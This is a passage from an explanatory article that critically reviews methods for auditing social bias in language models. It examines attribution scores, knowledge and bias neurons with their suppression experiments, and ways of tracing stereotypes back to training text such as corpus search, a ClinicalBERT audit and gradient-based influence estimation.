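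The weights also make the scores depend on word frequency again. "Americans" makes up 60% of the average, so its score can't exceed −ln 0.60, or 0.51, however strongly the model links Americans with laziness. "Mauritians" makes up 1%, so its limit is −ln 0.01, or 4.6. A common group's stereotype may therefore look weak because the group is mostly being compared with itself. Giving every group on a fixed list the same weight would avoid this, but the auditor would again have to choose the list.

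Shilpika and colleagues tested eight small models, with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on seven prompts. Tokens that were easy to guess from the rest of the prompt mostly scored close to zero. None of the prompts concerned social groups, so the experiment does not show whether the score detects bias.

That could hide the influence of a group's name. If a tokenizer splits "Mauritians" into "Maurit" and "ians", each part is easy to guess from the other, so both may score near zero even when the whole name strongly affects the response. The replacements can also be strange. In one prompt where the tokenizer had split "Passage", Llama 3.2 1B gave "entence" a higher probability than "age" as the second part, which would make "Passentence". For a group's name, the average should run over whole names, with all their tokens replaced together.

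## Whether high-scoring neurons and layers store an association

Attribution scores can also divide a prediction among the internal parts of a model. Several research groups have used such scores to trace bias to particular neurons. Their argument usually goes like this:

1. A neuron has a high attribution score when the model makes biased predictions.
2. Setting the neuron to zero lowers the measured bias.
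3. Therefore, the neuron stores the association between the group and the trait.

A neuron that makes common words more likely could also score high, and setting it to zero could also lower the measured bias. So these two results together don't show that a neuron stores an association.

Most of this work concerns the neurons in a model's MLPs, which process each token separately. Each neuron has a fixed output vector and an activation, which is a number that depends on the context. The MLP multiplies the two and adds the result to the token's state. The context therefore changes only the size and sign of the vector that the neuron adds.

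### Knowledge neurons

The method began with facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts in a version of BERT with 12 layers and 3,072 neurons per layer. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they raised one neuron's activation from zero to its real value a and added up the gradients of the probability of "Dublin" along the way:

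score = a · ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂P/∂w, evaluated at w = αa, dα

Here w is the neuron's activation and P is the probability of the correct answer. This is integrated gradients applied to a neuron instead of an input word, with zero as the baseline.

Some high-scoring neurons might respond to the grammar of the prompt rather than to the fact. To filter these out, the researchers wrote each fact in about nine ways and kept only neurons that scored highly in most of them. They adjusted the filter until it left an average of two to five neurons per fact. The final average of 4.1 is therefore weak evidence of how compactly BERT stores facts.

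Across 34 kinds of fact, setting the high-scoring neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect. Two facts of different kinds, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared only 0.09 neurons on average.

The suppression result is less independent of the scores than it looks. Because only one neuron changes along the path, the sum rule gives

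score = P(neuron at its real value) − P(neuron at zero)

A neuron's score is the drop in probability that setting it to zero would cause. Suppressing one neuron and measuring the drop therefore gives nearly the same measurement as its score, at least on the same prompt. Researchers get new evidence when they suppress several neurons together or test them on different sentences.

### Integrated gap gradients

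A stereotype involves a comparison between groups, so Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil Is in the Neurons*, replaced the probability of one answer with the gap between two. Their method, integrated gap gradients, uses the output

F = | p(group 1) − p(group 2) |

They filled 17 templates, such as "The Gender of this lonely person is ___", with 600 forms of positive and negative adjectives. Combining these with 19 pairs of groups, including female and male, gave 193,800 prompts. They then set to zero every neuron whose score was at least a fifth of the highest.

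The table shows the effect on StereoSet, where a stereotype score of 50 means no overall preference. The language score is the percentage of sentences in which the model prefers a meaningful word to an unrelated one, such as "fish" in "Girls tend to be more fish than boys". FairBERTa is a version of RoBERTa trained to be less biased. The last column gives the results of applying ordinary integrated gradients to each group separately and silencing all the neurons found for either group.

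| Model | Measure | Original | Gap neurons silenced | Neurons for either group silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Stereotype score | 56.9 | 52.8 | 51.0 |
| | Language score | 87.3 | 86.6 | 31.5 |
| RoBERTa | Stereotype score | 62.5 | 57.4 | 53.8 |
| | Language score | 91.7 | 91.4 | 30.6 |
| FairBERTa | Stereotype score | 58.6 | 53.4 | 52.3 |
| | Language score | 91.9 | 91.1 | 37.4 |

Silencing the gap neurons lowered the stereotype score by four to five points and hardly affected the language score. Silencing the neurons for either group made the models worse than random guessing at recognising sensible sentences, so their better stereotype scores are weak evidence of less stereotyping.

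Liu and colleagues describe the output as a gap in logits, but their formula uses probabilities. As the tripling example showed, a gap between probabilities depends on how common the group words are. Suppose that without a certain neuron, a model gives group A a probability of 0.10 and group B a probability of 0.01:

| Effect of the neuron | A | B | Change in probability gap | Change in ln p(A) − ln p(B) |
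|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles both | 0.20 | 0.02 | +0.09 | 0 |
| Triples B only | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.02 | −1.10 |

A neuron that doubles both probabilities gets a high score even though it favours neither group. A neuron that links the trait specifically to B gets a negative score because it narrows the gap. The method would therefore switch off the harmless neuron and keep the one that encodes the stereotype. Using the signed difference in log-probability would avoid both mistakes.

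The StereoSet results don't show whether this happened. Pikuliak and colleagues found that much of RoBERTa's stereotype score remains when the sentences are about a different group. Silencing neurons could therefore lower the score by weakening the model's preference for certain trait words, whichever group the sentence describes. Recomputing the results with Pikuliak and colleagues' control groups would show how much of the improvement comes from reduced stereotyping.

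### Forward and backward scores

*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* extends the approach to more than two groups and to models that continue a text. It begins by choosing cue words, which are adjectives and nouns likely to trigger a biased prediction. GPT-4 helps compile the candidates. For each one, the method places the word in templates such as "The gender of this ___ person is", averages the model's probabilities for the groups, and calculates the entropy of the result:

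H = −(sum of p(g) · ln p(g) over every group g)

Entropy is highest when all groups are equally likely and zero when one group is certain. The method keeps the words with the lowest entropy. For gender in Llama 3.1 8B, the top adjectives were "gentle", "nurturing", "sensitive", "soft" and "sweet". For religion, they included "extremist" and "monastic".

The researchers checked the gender cues against the model's word vectors. In Llama 3.1, an adjective cue's similarity to male words differed from its similarity to female words by 0.043 on average, compared with 0.028 for all the candidates. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the corresponding figures were 0.064 and 0.061, so the selection made little difference.

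The method then scores the inputs to the projection layer, which turns the model's final state into logits. It uses integrated gradients from a baseline of zero, with two different outputs:

- The forward score uses 1/H, so it measures how much an input concentrates the prediction on particular groups after a cue word.
- The backward score puts each group in the prompt and measures how much the model's probabilities for the cue words differ between groups, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is zero when every group gets the same probabilities.

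Neither the choice of cue words nor the forward score corrects for the groups' priors. In the invented corpus from the first section, "lazy" brings the two groups' probabilities closer to equal, so 1/H falls from 18 to 2.2. An input that links "lazy" with B therefore gets a negative forward score, while one that favours A regardless of the cue gets a positive score.

The backward score handles frequency better because the group words are part of the prompt, so a cue word that is common after every group doesn't create a difference. But the divergence is calculated from probabilities, so common cue words still influence it more than rare ones.

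To reduce bias, the method fixes the highest-scoring inputs at a constant value. These are the results for gender, with integrated gap gradients for comparison. The WinoBias figure is the percentage-point difference between how often the model chooses the stereotyped pronoun and how often it chooses the opposite one.

| Method | Llama 3.1, StereoSet | Llama 3.1, WinoBias | Llama 3.2, StereoSet | Llama 3.2, WinoBias |
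|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.3 | 25.3 | 82.4 | 91.4 |
| Integrated gap gradients | 77.3 | 14.6 | 44.7 | 0.3 |
| Forward score | 68.8 | 5.1 | 69.6 | 18.7 |
| Backward score | 69.8 | 1.0 | 67.5 | 3.0 |

Both new scores reduced the measured bias while keeping StereoSet's language score above 97. With integrated gap gradients, Llama 3.2's language score fell from 97.7 to 66.4, and 13% of its WinoBias answers were neither of the two pronouns. The model appeared fairer partly because it had stopped giving sensible answers. This is consistent with the paper's theorem, which limits the change in bias by the size of the change in output. The researchers also note that a model with random outputs would show minimal bias.

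Even the successful results are weak evidence of storage because of where the intervention takes place. If h_j is one input to the projection layer, fixing it at a constant C changes the logit of each word w by

(C − h_j) · e_j(w)

where e_j(w) is a fixed weight for that word. The input can raise or lower a particular set of words, but the link between a group and a trait must already have formed in the earlier layers that set h_j. Some of these inputs probably also carry word frequency, since Cho and colleagues found a direction for it in the output embeddings.

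### When less bias means more damage

Researchers often compare suppressing high-scoring neurons with silencing the same number of random ones. Liu and colleagues found that silencing random neurons hardly changed the gap between groups. Suppressing neurons chosen by the forward score also reduced bias more than suppressing random neurons, across 50 random selections per category. But most neurons have little effect on any single prediction, so neurons chosen for their large effect should easily outperform random ones. Checking what else the selected neurons do is a harder test.

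In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) examined why Llama 7B, an early Llama model, tended to continue "The nurse is a" with "woman" and "The guard is a" with "man". They found two kinds of neuron.

The paper's "gender neurons" respond in opposite ways to "nurse" and "guard". One, in an attention head at layer 18, promotes words such as "himself" and "gentleman" when its activation is positive and "herself" and "actress" when it is negative. Its activation was 0.38 for "guard" and −0.41 for "nurse".

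The neurons that Yu and Ananiadou call general neurons act at the start token, which the model places before every prompt. In a model of this kind, a token receives information only from earlier tokens. No tokens come before the start token, so its activations are the same whether the prompt mentions a nurse or a guard. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that the role of these neurons is to raise the probability of common words.

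Silencing two general neurons reduced accuracy on arithmetic from 51.9% to 7.5% and on reading comprehension from 63.5% to 31.5%. Yet both neurons ranked among the ten most important for gender bias across 1,000 sentences. Averaging over more sentences doesn't remove such neurons, because they are active in every sentence. The paraphrase filter used by Dai and colleagues can't reliably remove them either, because it discards neurons that depend on the wording, and general neurons contribute regardless of wording.

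Yu and Ananiadou then compared ways of choosing 50 neurons to silence. StereoSet's combined score rises as the stereotype score approaches 50 and as the language score increases, so higher is better.

| Neurons silenced in Llama 7B | StereoSet, combined | Arithmetic | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 51.9% | 63.5% |
| Chosen by their estimated contribution to predictions | 70.4 | 2.0% | 28.5% |
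| Chosen after excluding start-token neurons and checking side effects | 61.6 | 52.0% | 63.5% |

The model with the best bias score had lost almost all its ability to do arithmetic. Selecting neurons more carefully preserved the model's abilities but improved the bias score by only about three points. The unchanged reading comprehension result is better evidence than the arithmetic result that this edit did little harm, because arithmetic was one of the tasks used to choose the neurons.

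Damage can also be more specific. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, tested whether neurons for gender stereotypes also support ordinary knowledge of gender, such as the fact that a sister is female. They selected neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B using stereotyped prompts such as "The gender of the nurturing person is?" and silenced the top 50. These are the average probabilities for Llama:

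| Prompts | Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | Expected gender | 67.7% | 47.0% |
| | Opposite gender | 28.9% | 23.8% |
| | Neutral word | 3.4% | 29.2% |
| Factual | Correct gender | 91.5% | 79.9% |
| | Opposite gender | 7.2% | 12.4% |
| | Neutral word | 1.3% | 7.8% |

The edit weakened factual gender more than the stereotype, at least as measured by the ratio between the expected and the opposite gender. That ratio fell from 12.8 to 6.5 on factual prompts, but only from 2.3 to 2.0 on stereotyped ones. The expected answer did lose more probability on stereotyped prompts than on factual ones, but most of what it lost went to neutral words such as "person". OLMo showed the same pattern.

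Veloso and Schütze also examined circuits, which are sets of connections between model parts that are sufficient for a task. In Llama, the circuit for predicting gender from stereotyped words fully reproduced the model's performance at predicting gender from pronouns. They conclude that stereotyped and factual gender are severely entangled, and that bias benchmarks can hide the loss of factual knowledge. A neuron that promotes "female" after both "nurturing" and "sister" contributes to the stereotype, but it doesn't store a link between women and nurturing.

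### The same method applied to grammar

If the method for finding knowledge neurons also works on things that aren't knowledge, its success with facts is weaker evidence of what the neurons store. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied it to the grammatical rule that "this" and "that" go with singular nouns and "these" and "those" with plural ones.

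In BERT, the method picked out one neuron for singular words and another for plural words. It found the plural neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and the singular neuron for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Both neurons were in the upper layers, like the neurons for facts, and met similar numerical criteria.

Silencing the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely and most singular words more likely. But it also made "scattered" less likely, even though that word can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". "Scattered" appears mostly with plurals in text, so the neuron seems to track co-occurrence rather than the grammatical rule. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons hold "token expression patterns", or patterns in which words appear together, rather than knowledge.

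Silencing the neurons also had only a small effect, reversing BERT's choice of word in at most 5.2% of grammatical tests. Most of the information needed for the choice must therefore be stored elsewhere or have backups.

Niu and colleagues found a similar weakness in ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing an MLP's weights. After they edited GPT-2 XL to output that the capital of Canada is Rome, it still output that Ottawa is the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, its output recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

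These results are stronger evidence against stored knowledge than against stored associations. A stereotype learned from co-occurrence could work just as "scattered" does, by making a trait word more likely after a group word without any belief about the group. Other neurons could also still store facts even if some handle grammar, since a model has to learn both. But the experiment does show that finding a small set of high-scoring neurons with measurable effects isn't evidence that those neurons store social content.

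### The same neurons across unrelated facts

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) makes a stronger claim about GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model. Balogh identified 27 neurons in the final layer that seem to control how the MLP adjusts predictions. Some of them promote common words such as "the", "in" and "and". Balogh then applied the knowledge-neuron method to that layer, using 20 factual prompts.

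On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt belonged to this group, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight neurons in the group were each among the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. If these neurons stored particular facts, different ones should have scored highly for Paris and Jupiter. Balogh compares them to highway signs, meaning that they direct information without storing it.

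Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 prompts, hardly changed for two and fell for one. According to Balogh, these neurons push the model towards common grammatical words, so removing them makes the factual answer more likely.

The rise is puzzling because a positive score means silencing the neuron alone lowers the answer's probability. It could occur if the ranking included neurons with large negative scores, or if silencing 20 neurons together had a different effect from silencing each alone. Repeating the experiment and reporting the sign of each score would help distinguish these explanations.

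The result also covers only one layer of one small model and 20 prompts. Balogh says that chance is too lenient a standard, since neurons with a large influence on everything will rank highly, and leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts. The evidence from BERT points the other way, because facts of different kinds shared almost no neurons and silencing the selected neurons lowered the correct answer's probability. But Dai and colleagues kept about four neurons per fact after filtering, whereas Balogh used the top 20 for each prompt, so the studies differ in more than the model.

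An audit that used only prompts about social groups could still mistake neurons like Balogh's for bias neurons.

### Why scores peak in the last layers

Bias neurons tend to lie close to the output. Liu and colleagues found 56% of them in BERT's final layer and 36% in RoBERTa's. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* also found them concentrated in the later layers. But the neurons for facts and grammar were in BERT's later layers too, so this location isn't specific to bias.

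The first two layers contained 26% of the bias neurons in FairBERTa, up from 3% in RoBERTa, while the average number of bias neurons barely changed, from 10.4 to 10.1. Liu and colleagues suggest that moving these neurons away from the output made the model fairer. The stable average is uninformative, however, because the cut-off for counting a bias neuron is a fifth of the highest score in the same model. If every score fell by half, so would the cut-off, and the number of bias neurons would stay the same.

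*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* compares the layers where a model contains information about stereotypes with the layers where that information affects its answer. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. In one question, a grandson and grandfather try to book a cab by phone, and the model is asked who was uncomfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, but Llama chose the grandfather in every language except Turkish.

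To locate the information, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, on each layer's activations. The probe had to tell whether a question ended with the correct answer or the stereotyped one. To measure the effect on the answer, they used attribution patching, a fast approximation to swapping activations between two runs of the model. In one comparison, the clean run includes a sentence that settles the question, such as one saying that the grandson struggled with the app, and the corrupted run omits it. The score of layer ℓ is

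score(ℓ) ≈ (gradient of m at the corrupted activations) · (clean activations − corrupted activations)

where m is the logit of the correct option minus that of its strongest competitor. Actually swapping the activations would require a new run for every layer. The approximation needs only the two runs and one set of gradients.

The probes worked best in the middle layers, with peak scores of 0.85 to 0.90 on a scale where chance is about 0.5. Attribution peaked at the final layer in all three models. The two peaks were separated by 53% of the model's depth in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen.

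One reason for the gap is that a model has to process a passage's meaning before it can choose a word. Middle layers can represent that meaning in a form that a probe can easily decode, and later layers then turn it into logits. The probe may also detect something other than a stereotype. In these questions, the passage contradicts the stereotyped answer, so a probe could succeed by detecting that the answer is wrong.

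The late peak in attribution would be expected for almost any question. The answer depends directly on the last token's state at the final layer, so swapping in the clean state there restores the whole clean answer. Swapping that token's state at an earlier layer usually restores only part of it, because later layers still use the other tokens' states. Swapping every token's state would restore the clean answer at any layer, and differences between layers would come only from the approximation. A high score at the final layer therefore does not show that the stereotype is stored there.

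The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into many features, only some of which are active at once. They selected features that responded differently to stereotyped answers than to other answers. In one set for Llama, 123 of the 139 features with available descriptions matched the relevant social category, such as age or disability. These matches are better evidence of social content than a high score alone.

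However, removing these features one at a time had mixed effects, which suggests that a feature can concern the right group without promoting the stereotype. In that set, removal lowered measured bias in 62.5% of tests, but the reduction was statistically significant in only 9.6% of tests. That share was between 1.8% and 4.3% in the other three sets. Chance alone would produce about 2.5% at the usual 5% level. For disability, removing features increased bias on average in the first Llama set and reduced it in Gemma.

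### What the suppression experiments do establish

Suppression can still show that a neuron influenced a particular model's prediction, if silencing the neuron changes that prediction. A correlation between activation and bias couldn't show this. This may be enough for someone who wants to change a model's behaviour, provided the change holds on new sentences and does no other harm. The more careful edit of Llama 7B met both conditions on the tasks tested, though its benefit was small.

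Comparing two groups also removes much irrelevant activity, because any contribution that raises both probabilities by the same amount cancels from the gap. This may be why silencing the gap neurons did so little harm to BERT and RoBERTa, although silencing the neurons for either group may also have removed more neurons.

The best evidence against a pure frequency effect is how little the neuron sets overlap. Liu and colleagues divided their prompts by pair of groups and by type of adjective (negative or positive, each in its basic, comparative and superlative form). For ethnicity in BERT, each combination of group pair and adjective type had an average of 14.6 neurons, but two combinations shared an average of only 0.34. If the neurons responded only to how common the words "Asian" and "European" are, the same neurons should appear whatever the adjective.

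Five ethnic pairs and six types of adjective give 435 possible comparisons, 75 of which involve the same pair of groups. Even if all the overlap occurred in those 75, the two sets of neurons in each comparison would share an average of only about 2 of their 14.6 neurons (0.34 × 435 / 75), assuming that the average overlap of 0.34 gives every comparison equal weight. Most of these neurons must therefore depend on the adjective as well as the group words.

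But the low overlap also counts against the idea that the neurons store stereotypes. A neuron that links a group with laziness should respond to both "lazy" and "lazier". By the same calculation, BERT prompts with the same political groups and the same tone shared fewer than 0.1 neurons on average, out of roughly 3.5 per prompt. The neurons may respond partly to grammatical form, as the plural neuron did.

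### The missing test

The most direct way to separate these explanations is to repeat the whole procedure on words that match the group words in frequency but have no social content. No published study of neurons appears to have done this. The closest experiments each did only part of it. Niu and colleagues used words without social content but didn't match their frequency to that of group words. Veloso and Schütze compared stereotypes with facts, but the facts also concerned gender. Apsel and Jones tested non-social associations, such as the one between "cause" and unpleasant words, but measured only the models' answers.

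A full test would need two kinds of control. One would pair two words, neither of which the context favours, such as "green" and "yellow" in "The colour of this famous car is ___". The other would contain a real association without social content, such as "sweet" over "sour" in "The taste of this ripe fruit is ___". The words in each pair should match the two group words in token count and in prior probability under the model.

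The auditor would select neurons on the group prompts, silence them, and measure the change in the difference between log-probabilities on all three kinds of prompt:

| What the neurons respond to | Group prompts | Association without social content | No association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Associations in general | Changes | Changes | Little change |
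| The social association | Changes | Little change | Little change |

The auditor should also run the selection on the control prompts and count how many of the same neurons appear. Each kind of control needs many word pairs, since any single pair may have associations that nobody noticed. This is practical for a model like BERT. Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds to find the neurons for a fact with nine prompts. At that speed, a hundred control pairs with 1,700 prompts each would take about three days.

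Neurons that passed this test would carry a group-specific association, but the test couldn't show whether the model had recalled that association or inferred it from another group. If a model learned from its training text that Germans are punctual and applied this to Liechtensteiners, the same neurons could produce both predictions, and silencing them would weaken both.

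## Tracing an association to the training text

Attribution scores depend only on the finished model and its input. Suppose two training texts produced identical models, but only one of the texts called Liechtensteiners punctual. Every score would be the same for both models, even though one would be repeating an association from its training text and the other would be producing one that its text didn't contain. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs evidence about the training text, which can come from searching the text, estimating which documents influenced an output, or changing the text and retraining the model.

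Few companies publish their training text, so researchers do this mainly with open models such as OLMo and Pythia.

### Searching the text for foods and clothes

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) developed a search method called MEMOed and applied it to OLMo-7B, whose training text is public. For each of 110 cultures, the model generated 300 completions about food and 300 about clothing, from prompts such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". A second model then picked out the items named in each completion.

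For each culture and item, MEMOed checks the documents that contain the item. A document counts as evidence for the link if it meets both conditions in either row:

| Test | Mentions of the culture | Distance between culture and item |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document | At least as many as of all other cultures combined | Up to 2,048 tokens |
| Single passage | Fewer than that, but at least half as many | Up to two sentences |

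The limit of 2,048 tokens is the most text OLMo-7B processes at once. The strength of the link is then

contribution score = documents that pass / all documents that contain the item

MEMOed compares this score across every culture for which the model produced the item. If a culture's score is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average (a z-score of 2.6), the item counts as memorised for that culture. Z-scores are unreliable with five or fewer cultures, so in those cases MEMOed picks the highest-scoring culture if its score exceeds 1/110.

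Li and colleagues sorted the model's answers into four kinds of association. These are the results for food:

| Kind | Meaning | Example | Share of distinct items | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | The text links the item to this culture unusually strongly | Miso soup for Japan | 46% | 4% |
| Diffuse | The model produces the item for at least half of all cultures | Chicken | 4% | 79% |
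| Cross-culture generalisation | The item is memorised for a different culture | Biryani for Pakistan | (counted as memorised) | 11% |
| Weak-association generalisation | The item is a broader version or a combination of others | Grilled chicken for Indonesia | 39% | 5% |

Nearly half of the 2,370 distinct foods were memorised for some culture, but only 4.12% of responses, averaged over the cultures, were memorised associations. The first figure counts each food once, however often the model named it. For clothing, the figures were 26% of items and 0.76% of responses. The averages hide large differences between cultures. Memorised foods made up about 42% of responses for Mexico and none for Trinidad.

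In 11% of responses, the model named a food it had memorised for a culture other than the one it was describing. In only 4% did it name a food it had memorised for the right culture. If stereotypes follow the same pattern, a model will often apply a trait it learned about one nationality to another.

But failing MEMOed's test doesn't prove that the model generated the link. Biryani counts as memorised for India and as a generalisation for Pakistan, although plenty of text presumably describes biryani as Pakistani. The test selects outliers, so a strong link can fail because another culture's is stronger. An item that the model produced for only six or seven cultures can never count as memorised, because even a culture with all the evidence would have a z-score of at most about 2.45, which is below the threshold. If two cultures split the evidence for a dish equally, the model has to produce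 it for about 16 cultures before either can pass.

The test can also err the other way. Dividing by the number of documents that contain the item corrects for how common the item is, but not for how common the culture is. A culture that appears in a tenth of all documents will appear in many documents about any food. PMI would correct for both. The missing correction may partly explain why cultures with more documents had more memorised foods (rank correlation 0.67). Li and colleagues' explanation, which could also be true, is that the rarer cultures appeared too seldom in the training data for the model to memorise much about them.

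### How common items crowd out specific ones

A model can have a strong association and still hardly ever express it. Suppose a model gives "chicken" a probability of 0.2 and "pho" a probability of 0.00001 when the prompt names no culture. If naming Vietnam makes "pho" 2,000 times as likely, its probability rises to 0.02. If "chicken" stays at 0.2, the model will still write it ten times as often as "pho".

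Li and colleagues found evidence of this crowding out. The more common a diffuse item was in the training text, the more cultures the model produced it for, with rank correlations of 0.52 for food and 0.55 for clothing. They also report that nearly every diffuse clothing item, such as "t-shirt", was at least 1,000 times as common as the memorised ones. That figure is an average of the ratios to each memorised item, so it depends mostly on the rarest ones. If one memorised item appears 100 times and another 100,000 times, an item that appears a million times is 10,000 times as common as the first and 10 times as common as the second. The average ratio is about 5,000, although the item is only about 20 times as common as the average memorised one.

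Rarely mentioned cultures had fewer memorised items of their own, and responses about them more often contained foods memorised for other cultures. Those foods tended to come from cultures with many documents about food.

An auditor who samples text and counts traits can therefore miss a recalled stereotype that comparing log-probabilities would reveal. In the pho example, the log-probability of "pho" rises by 7.6, while that of "chicken" does not rise.

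### An audit of clinical notes

While MEMOed searches for text that supports a link, Soetan (2026) searched for text that contradicts one, in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*. ClinicalBERT is a version of BERT for medical text that Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*. It was trained on the notes in the MIMIC-III hospital database.

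Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, such as "The ___ patient became ___ when attempts were made to reposition them". Soetan filled the first blank with one of eight combinations of race and gender, and the model predicted the word in the second. Soetan compared each prediction with the one for white men, using log-probability scores for words about behaviour and plain probabilities for words about patients' choices, such as "agreed" and "declined". Soetan then checked whether the same word was more or less frequent in the notes of patients of that race than in those of white patients. If the two differences had opposite signs, Soetan classed the bias as generated by the model.

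Of 32 significant findings, 21 contradicted the notes, including 12 of the 15 about Black patients. Soetan concludes that ClinicalBERT's bias is mostly model-generated and that rebalancing the training text is unlikely to be enough to fix it. These are some of the comparisons, with rates per 10,000 words:

| Word and group | Model's probability, compared with white men | Rate in the group's notes | Rate in white patients' notes | Result |
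|---|---|---|---|---|
| "requested", Black men and women | Lower | 8.46 | 4.49 | Contradiction |
| "refused", Black women | Lower | 15.38 | 7.75 | Contradiction |
| "agreed", Black men and women | Lower | 5.38 | 5.17 | Contradiction |
| "agitated", Hispanic men | Higher | 4.17 | 4.38 | Contradiction |
| "confused", Hispanic men and women | Lower | 8.33 | 10.56 | Agreement |

Contradictions would be rare if the model had simply copied these rates, and would make up about half the findings if the rates had nothing to do with its predictions. A fair coin gives a split at least as uneven as 21 to 11 about 11% of the time. The result is evidence against simple copying, but it doesn't establish that the model tends to reverse what the notes contain. A roughly even split could also mean that the audit counted the wrong text.

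Even the 11% assumes that the 32 findings are independent, which they aren't. The audit has word rates for each race but not for each gender, so the findings on "requested" for Black men and for Black women are checked against the same pair of rates. Soetan itemises 17 findings. One concerns white women, for whom there is no racial comparison, and the other 16 use only 11 different comparisons between rates. Thirteen of those 16 are contradictions. By subtraction, eight of the 16 findings that the paper doesn't itemise must be contradictions.

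Some of the rates also seem to rest on very few words. Every rate for Hispanic patients is a multiple of 4.17, which is what one occurrence in 2,400 words would give, so "agitated" may appear only once in the Hispanic patients' notes that Soetan counted. The rates for Black patients fit a sample of about 13,000 words, in which "agreed" would appear seven times. At the rate for white patients, it would appear 6.7 times in a sample of that size. The sign of such a small difference is close to random, but the audit gives it the same weight as the twofold difference for "refused". The paper also reports "compliance" as more common in Black patients' notes in one place and more common in white patients' notes in another.

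The main problem is that the counts come from patients' records and not from the text near the group word, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. The audit took each patient's race from a separate table that the model never saw, so ClinicalBERT could only learn what "Black" predicts from passages that contain the word. Suppose "refused" is twice as common in Black patients' notes as in white patients' notes, but less common in sentences containing "Black" than in those containing "white". A model that learned those sentences perfectly would give "refused" a lower probability for Black patients. The audit's method would classify this as model-generated, even though the model learned it from the notes. Soetan acknowledges that the counts ignore context and recommends adding it in future work.

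According to Soetan, ClinicalBERT's developers continued the training of BERT, which had already learned from general text. An association that contradicts the hospital notes could have come from that earlier text. Running the same sentences through the original BERT would be a simple check, because any bias that appears there can't have started with the clinical training.

The audit has no control words either. For Black patients, the model made "requested" and "agreed" less likely, but also "refused" and "declined". Soetan interprets this as a denial of agency, since the words cover both cooperation and resistance. But because words with opposite meanings fell together, the cause may be a shift that affects many similar verbs. Measuring verbs such as "slept" and "walked" in the same sentences would show whether the effect is specific to words about choice.

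### Text that mentions a stereotype without endorsing it

Even counts of nearby words don't reveal what a passage claims. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, give the example of a sentence that begins "Not every white person is racist". Another reports that three white men made racist comments while assaulting someone. Each would add one to the count of "white" appearing near "racist".

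Udagawa and colleagues therefore classified sentences from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages widely used for training. One small model removed sentences in which the group word doesn't describe people, such as those about Asian cuisine. Another labeled each remaining sentence as positive, neutral or negative about the group.

This made the word lists much more informative. By frequency alone, the words most typical of sentences about Arabs were mainly names such as "Palestinian" and "Syrian". Among words that also tended to appear in negative sentences, "terrorist" ranked first. Words typical of positive sentences included "generosity" and "hospitality".

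The researchers then removed enough negative sentences to lower their share to 1% for every group. "Terrorist" became less than half as likely in sentences about Arabs, while "hospitality" became slightly more likely. They didn't train a model on the altered text, so it is unknown whether this would reduce a model's bias.

Their classifier judges a sentence's tone, which isn't quite the same as whether it endorses a stereotype. "Germans are punctual" is positive but still a stereotype. A model may also learn a slander from an article that rejects it, since models can learn which words occur together without learning whether a sentence affirms or denies the connection. An association learned only from such rebuttals would be generated, because the text doesn't support it, but a co-occurrence count would make it look recalled.

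### Estimating which documents influenced an output

A search finds documents that look relevant, but it doesn't show whether they affected the model. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, found some connection between relevance and influence. In Pythia models, documents that contained related phrases from both a question and its answer had more influence than documents with only one of the phrases.

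They estimated influence with gradients, as most training-data attribution does for large models. The idea comes from how training works. A training step on document m moves the model's weights a small distance η against the gradient of the document's loss, g_m. (The loss is the penalty for poor predictions.) If g_q is the gradient of the loss on the output being studied, that step changes its loss by about

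change in loss ≈ −η · (g_q · g_m)

When the product g_q · g_m is positive, the document makes the output more likely. An auditor can rank every document by this product without retraining the model.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied a refined version called TrackStar to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training text. The most important refinement corrects for gradient size. Long or repetitive documents tend to have large gradients, so without a correction they rank highly for every query. TrackStar divides each gradient by its length, leaving only its direction. Invented numbers show the difference:

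| Document | Length of gradient | Agreement in direction | Score without correction | Score with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, irrelevant page | 50 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Short, relevant passage | 2 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.30 |

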